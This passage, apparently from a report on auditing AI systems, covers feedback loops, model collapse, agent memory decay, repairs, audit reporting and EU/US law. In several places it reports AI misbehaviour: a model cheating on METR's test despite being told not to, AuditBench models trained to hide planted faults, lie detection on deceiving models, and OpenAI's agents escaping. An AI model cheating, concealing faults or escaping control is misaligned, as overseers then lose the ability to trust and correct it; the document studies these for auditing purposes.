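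Reweighting fails if some cases have no chance of approval, because weights can't replace missing data. It is also unreliable when the chance is very small. At a 0.1% chance, each approved loan would count 1,000 times, so a single default could greatly change the estimate. The system should also record each approval probability when it makes the decision, because the probability may be impossible to reconstruct after the model changes.

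Reweighting also can't undo the system's effect on the outcome. If a high interest rate causes some customers to default, reweighting those defaults won't show how many would have defaulted at a lower rate. To find out, the bank has to offer the ordinary rate to a random share of the customers it would have charged more, then compare their default rate with that of the rest.

A third test compares models trained with and without the affected data. The auditor trains one model on all the records and another on only the randomly chosen cases, then tests both on random cases held back from training. The second model has far less data, so a fair comparison also needs a third model, trained on an equally small sample of ordinary records. If this third model does worse than the one trained on random cases, the system's past decisions have probably distorted its training data. The auditor can use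 records from before the system's launch instead of the random cases, but then any difference may be due to the passage of time.

#### A field trial in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a trial that used random decisions of this kind in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day was randomly assigned a patrol map made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and officers didn't know which they had. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests in the marked areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

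The trial is better evidence about real policing than the Oakland simulation, but it only compared an algorithm with analysts, who may have favoured the same neighbourhoods. The algorithm learned from reported crimes, mainly burglary and car theft, so extra arrests did not feed directly back into its data as they could in a system trained on arrests. The longest of the three trials lasted only 239 days. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol.

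#### Who bears the cost

Random decisions cost money and can hurt people. If each default in the lending example costs £2,000, the 24 defaults cost £48,000, less the interest the other 176 borrowers pay. Most of those borrowers gain from a loan the lender would otherwise have refused them, but the 24 who default may end up worse off than without it.

Whether a random choice is justified depends largely on what it replaces. Showing a few random videos in a feed does little harm. Randomly refusing good applicants would be harder to justify than randomly accepting doubtful ones, and withholding a treatment known to work would be indefensible. Random patrols subject people to police attention for no reason specific to them, but patrols based on a distorted record do that too, and they repeatedly target the same people.

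The Los Angeles trial avoided much of this difficulty because either map was a plausible way to plan the day's patrols. An organisation can likewise limit random choices to cases where it doubts which decision is better, and set a maximum number of cases and a point at which it will stop. But it then learns nothing about cases where it is confident and wrong. For those, it can sometimes leave the decision unchanged and have people check separately whether it was right, as with the cases a fraud detector dismissed.

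### Language models trained on model-written text

A language model's outputs can return as training data through the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. These figures count pages, including ones that AI only edited, so they don't show how much of a developer's training text is synthetic after filtering.

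*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what might happen if models learned from each other's text. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was 34 for the first model and increased by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original data. The researchers call this degeneration *model collapse*.

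When models are trained on earlier models' outputs, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 10,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents can't learn about it, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

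When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained each new model on all the original data plus the text from every earlier generation. Their language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, did as well as the first model or better. When new text replaced the old, the models got worse, and making the synthetic dataset larger only slowed the decline.

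The researchers also proved, for a simple linear model, that replacing old data and adding to it have different effects. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, round *i* adds error proportional to 1/*i*², so the total stays below 1.65 times the error added in the first round.

This is good evidence that collapse is avoidable, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is harmless. The language experiment used stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as its original data, so it didn't test the loss of human writing. With images of faces, error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

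Later theory has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but that without those assumptions collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse depends on whether a model learns, directly or through other models, from a source that has no stable data of its own.

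Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another called it evidence against collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unrealistic because developers don't delete their old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

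An auditor should therefore test for that loss by giving each new version the same questions about rare diseases, minor languages or unusual names. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists other warning signs, including less varied output and fewer distinct phrases. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's writing more uniform, so these signs don't prove that synthetic data is the cause. Retraining small models without the suspected text can show whether it is.

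### Loops within one deployment

An AI agent can create a feedback loop without retraining if it reads the results of its own earlier actions. It might rewrite a post after seeing how many likes the last version got, or save notes on one task and consult them on the next. Its weights stay fixed, so comparing model versions would not reveal the change in its behavior.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents based on GPT-4o-mini a memory of past tasks and varied what the agents could add to it. The figures are success rates.

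| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents tended to copy the stored answer to a similar task, including its mistakes, and then stored the copy. Checking outputs before storing them made this copying helpful, but the check had to be good. On the driving task, the agent did worse when it added memories approved by a language model than when it added none.

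A model can also write bad notes from correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite its notes on 19 puzzles that it could solve without notes. Although it had the correct solutions at each rewrite, its accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Some decline was likely by chance, because the researchers had chosen puzzles the model had already solved, but notes written from all the solutions at once caused no such decline. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

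Newer models that managed their own memory also improved and then declined. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its memory was still helping at the end. An audit near either model's peak would have found nothing wrong.

Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not remove it for good, because the agent may derive the same rule again from the record of actions the rule shaped. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They found an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. They also built an agent that keeps its records but discards its rules after each task. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons, although the old actions remain in its records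 and can still influence it.

The feedback loop can be as short as two steps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Telling them not to repeat themselves didn't help. Erasing the failed attempt and starting again was the worst remedy tested, because it restored the context that had led to the failure.

To check for such loops, an auditor can save copies of an agent's memory at regular intervals and run the same unseen tasks with each copy. For comparison, the auditor also runs the tasks with an empty memory and with the memory from launch. The weights stay the same, so a steady decline in performance across the copies points to the memory. The auditor then deletes the note suspected of causing it, lets the agent work for a while and checks whether the note returns. If it does, the auditor repeats the test after also removing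 the records of actions taken while the note was in use.

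## Repairing the fault, testing again and judging whether the audit was good enough

Deleting a bad note from an agent's memory changes what the agent reads next, but not the weights that led it to write the note. Other repairs have similar limits, because each changes only one part of the system.

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | What the model reads with each request | The learned habit, which can return if the instruction is missing or something outweighs it |
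| Filter the outputs | What reaches the user | A model that still produces the fault, and every case the filter misses |
| Remove data and retrain | The examples the model learns from | A target that rewards the habit, and other data that teach it |
| Change the target or reward and retrain | What training pushes on | Habits from earlier stages, and old outputs in the training data |
| Return to an earlier version | The weights | Older faults, and the cause of the new one if developers repeat the same training |
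| Withdraw the system | Whether anyone uses it | Past decisions, the records they created, and any faults in whatever replaces it |

The first two repairs are quick, and a company that rents its model from another developer may have no other options. They can limit the harm while somebody looks for the cause, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began restoring the previous version of the model. But they sometimes have no effect. In METR's 2025 test, a model cheated just as often after being asked not to. Classifiers and anomaly detectors usually can't read instructions, so the quick repair for them is to move the threshold, which typically means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, or the reverse.

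Deeper repairs often have to be combined. OpenAI removed both the reward that favoured goblins and the training examples that mentioned them. Either one, if left in place, might have kept the habit going.

The starting point for retraining also matters. AuditBench trained models to stop confessing to their planted behaviours, and the models kept the behaviours. A developer who trains a faulty model on the conversations that exposed the fault could likewise end up with a model that hides it better. Starting from a version saved before the fault appeared avoids this, but the developer has to repeat all the later training.

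### Testing the repair on cases nobody has used

Rerunning the test that found a fault can show an improvement even if nobody repaired anything. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of answering badly on each of 1,000 prompts. The auditor runs each prompt once and collects about 100 failures. If the auditor runs those 100 prompts again on the same chatbot, about 90 will pass. The auditor should therefore run the old version again on those prompts alongside the repaired one.

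If developers used the test cases in the repair, passing them is weaker evidence still, because the system may have learned only those cases. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained small networks to detect lies from language models' activations. All the training lies came from models that had been told to deceive. With the most data and access, the detectors scored an average AUC of 0.99 on new statements of that kind, but 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something. On one kind, two of the detectors did no better than guessing. More training data usually made this slightly worse.

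The detectors scored 0.99 on statements they had never seen, so holding back a random share of cases would not have exposed the weakness. An auditor should also hold back whole categories of cases, such as all those from one language, one hospital or one way of provoking the fault. The auditor should set these aside before anyone designs a repair and give them to someone who isn't working on it.

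The reserved cases become less trustworthy each time they are used to test a repair. Suppose a fault appears in 5% of runs and the reserve contains 50 prompts. A repair that does nothing has an 8% chance of passing all 50. If developers try ten such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. The auditor should record how many repairs the developers tried and keep a second reserve for testing the version the developers intend to release.

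A repair can also make other behavior worse. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question would pass any test for flattery. The same retest should therefore include ordinary cases that the old version handled well.

### What an audit report should say

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outsiders should assess advanced AI systems, what those assessments should cover or how the results should be disclosed. Without an agreed standard, readers have to judge an audit from its report.

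The report should describe the intended behaviour in testable terms and list the access the auditor had. It should include the share of planted faults the auditor found, because finding no other faults means little if the auditor missed most of the planted ones. It should also give the lowest rate of misbehaviour the audit could have detected, the findings under more than one definition of the fault, and the conditions that would require a new audit. Here is an invented example for an insurance company's chatbot.

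| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, with the system prompt customers get, 1–21 October |
| Intended behaviour | When a policy excludes a loss, the chatbot says so plainly |
| Access | Outputs, and 30,000 random conversations from customers who agreed to share them. No training data, reward signals or weights |
| Planted faults | We found the fault in 14 of 20 altered copies (70%; 95% interval 46–88%) and raised a false alarm on 1 of 10 sound copies |
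| Smallest detectable rate | Our judge catches about 90% of known faults. One that never appeared in the sample probably affects fewer than 1 in 9,000 conversations |
| Finding | In 500 cases with an excluded loss, the chatbot told 60 customers (12%) that they were covered. Counting vague answers too, it failed in 95 cases (19%) |
| Repair and retest | The company added an instruction. In 500 reserved cases, the figures were 10 (2%) and 45 (9%) |
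| Not examined | Attached files, languages other than English, customers who opted out, what staff do with the chatbot's notes, and whether the model recognised our tests |
| New audit needed if | The model, system prompt or policy wording changes, complaints double, or six months pass |

The repair looks more successful under one definition than under the other. False assurances fell by five sixths, but vague answers stayed at 7%. A company that reported only the first figure would overstate how well the repair worked.

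### Auditing the whole chain

The chatbot's model might be sound while the service as a whole misleads people. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits examine either a model by itself or a finished application from the outside, and so miss interactions between the parts.

In one hypothetical case, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies all this as a crisis, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the passing remark leads to a formal report. Each part may have done what its owner intended. An audit of the language model would find nothing wrong, and an audit of the application might find the needless report but not its cause.

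Different companies often control different parts of the chain, so nobody may be able to see all of it or know who should repair it. Testing every combination of parts is rarely possible, since ten components that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations. A more practical approach is to record what each part received and passed on, then replay failed cases with one part replaced at a time. The test should also include the people in the chain, just as an audit of an anomaly detector includes the operators who dismiss its alarms.

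Neumann and Singh make a conceptual case and don't test an audit method. They also acknowledge that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get around those instructions.

### How much access auditors should have

In the insurance example, the auditor couldn't tell whether the chatbot's training had rewarded vague answers. Such gaps are one reason to agree with Casper and colleagues that outputs alone can't support a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that wider access would make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability and give the public more reason to trust the result.

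Developers object that access could expose trade secrets and private information. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or bypass its safeguards. *Expanding External Access* says a leak by an evaluator is unlikely, but warns that supporting more evaluators could strain a developer's staff.

One compromise is to give auditors only the access their question requires. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and *Expanding External Access* proposes a set of levels to fill that gap. The lie-detection experiment suggests that a developer might satisfy some auditors without handing over the whole model. For lies of the kind they were trained on, detectors given 3,000 conversations and no activations had an average AUC of 0.90. Detectors that also had activations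 from the layer nearest the output reached 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average, though one of the four models was an exception.

Another compromise is to bring evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have not seen developers' live internal systems, so they can't easily judge whether the safeguards there are adequate. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Some researchers propose "safe harbour" agreements, which would protect good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and account bans.

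In practice, evaluators' access has varied widely. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, cites the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as evaluators with deeper access, which they used to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. METR and Apollo Research had also run pilots with developers. But access to model internals, training data and source code remained very limited. Later in 2026, the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

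### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places two duties directly relevant to this kind of audit on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, covers systems that keep learning after release. Their providers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems.

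The obligations for most of these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year. But the audit checks compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, so it could easily miss an ordinary learned fault. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and the escape of OpenAI's agents didn't qualify.

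#### Audits under the Digital Services Act

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already requires the largest online platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. The DSA applies to online platforms of any size, but the yearly audit is only for platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

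The first audit reports appeared at the end of 2024 and revealed little about how recommenders behave. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that auditors have a right to all relevant data, including data on algorithms. Yet the accounting firm EY, which audited YouTube, declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY also let Facebook define the law's ambiguous terms, so it partly judged the company by the company's own interpretation.

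*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked whether users could change their recommendations. For YouTube, EY said it had compared the recommender's outputs before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the controls existed and were easy to reach. KPMG said it couldn't establish whether TikTok's controls had worked throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender.

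TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while YouTube's auditors gave positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. This pattern comes from only four public reports, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence. If the pattern is general, it discourages auditors from stating what they could not examine. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing recommenders directly with simulated users. Such tests can contradict a platform's own account. Earlier research found, for example, that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

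Platforms can also change auditors. In the first round, FTI Consulting criticised X for not properly assessing how its recommender contributed to risks such as harm to public debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, says that X declined to act on the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO. BDO followed guidance from an industry group and gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. Albert found that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, out of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, say that the 2026 reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

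The strongest official criticism of a recommender has come from the regulator instead. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed could draw vulnerable users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, because it recommends more of whatever they interact with (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found its analysis and safeguards inadequate. KPMG's first audit had given no opinion on whether TikTok met its duties to assess and reduce such risks, because the Commission was already investigating. TikTok rejected the Commission's finding as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to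 change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).
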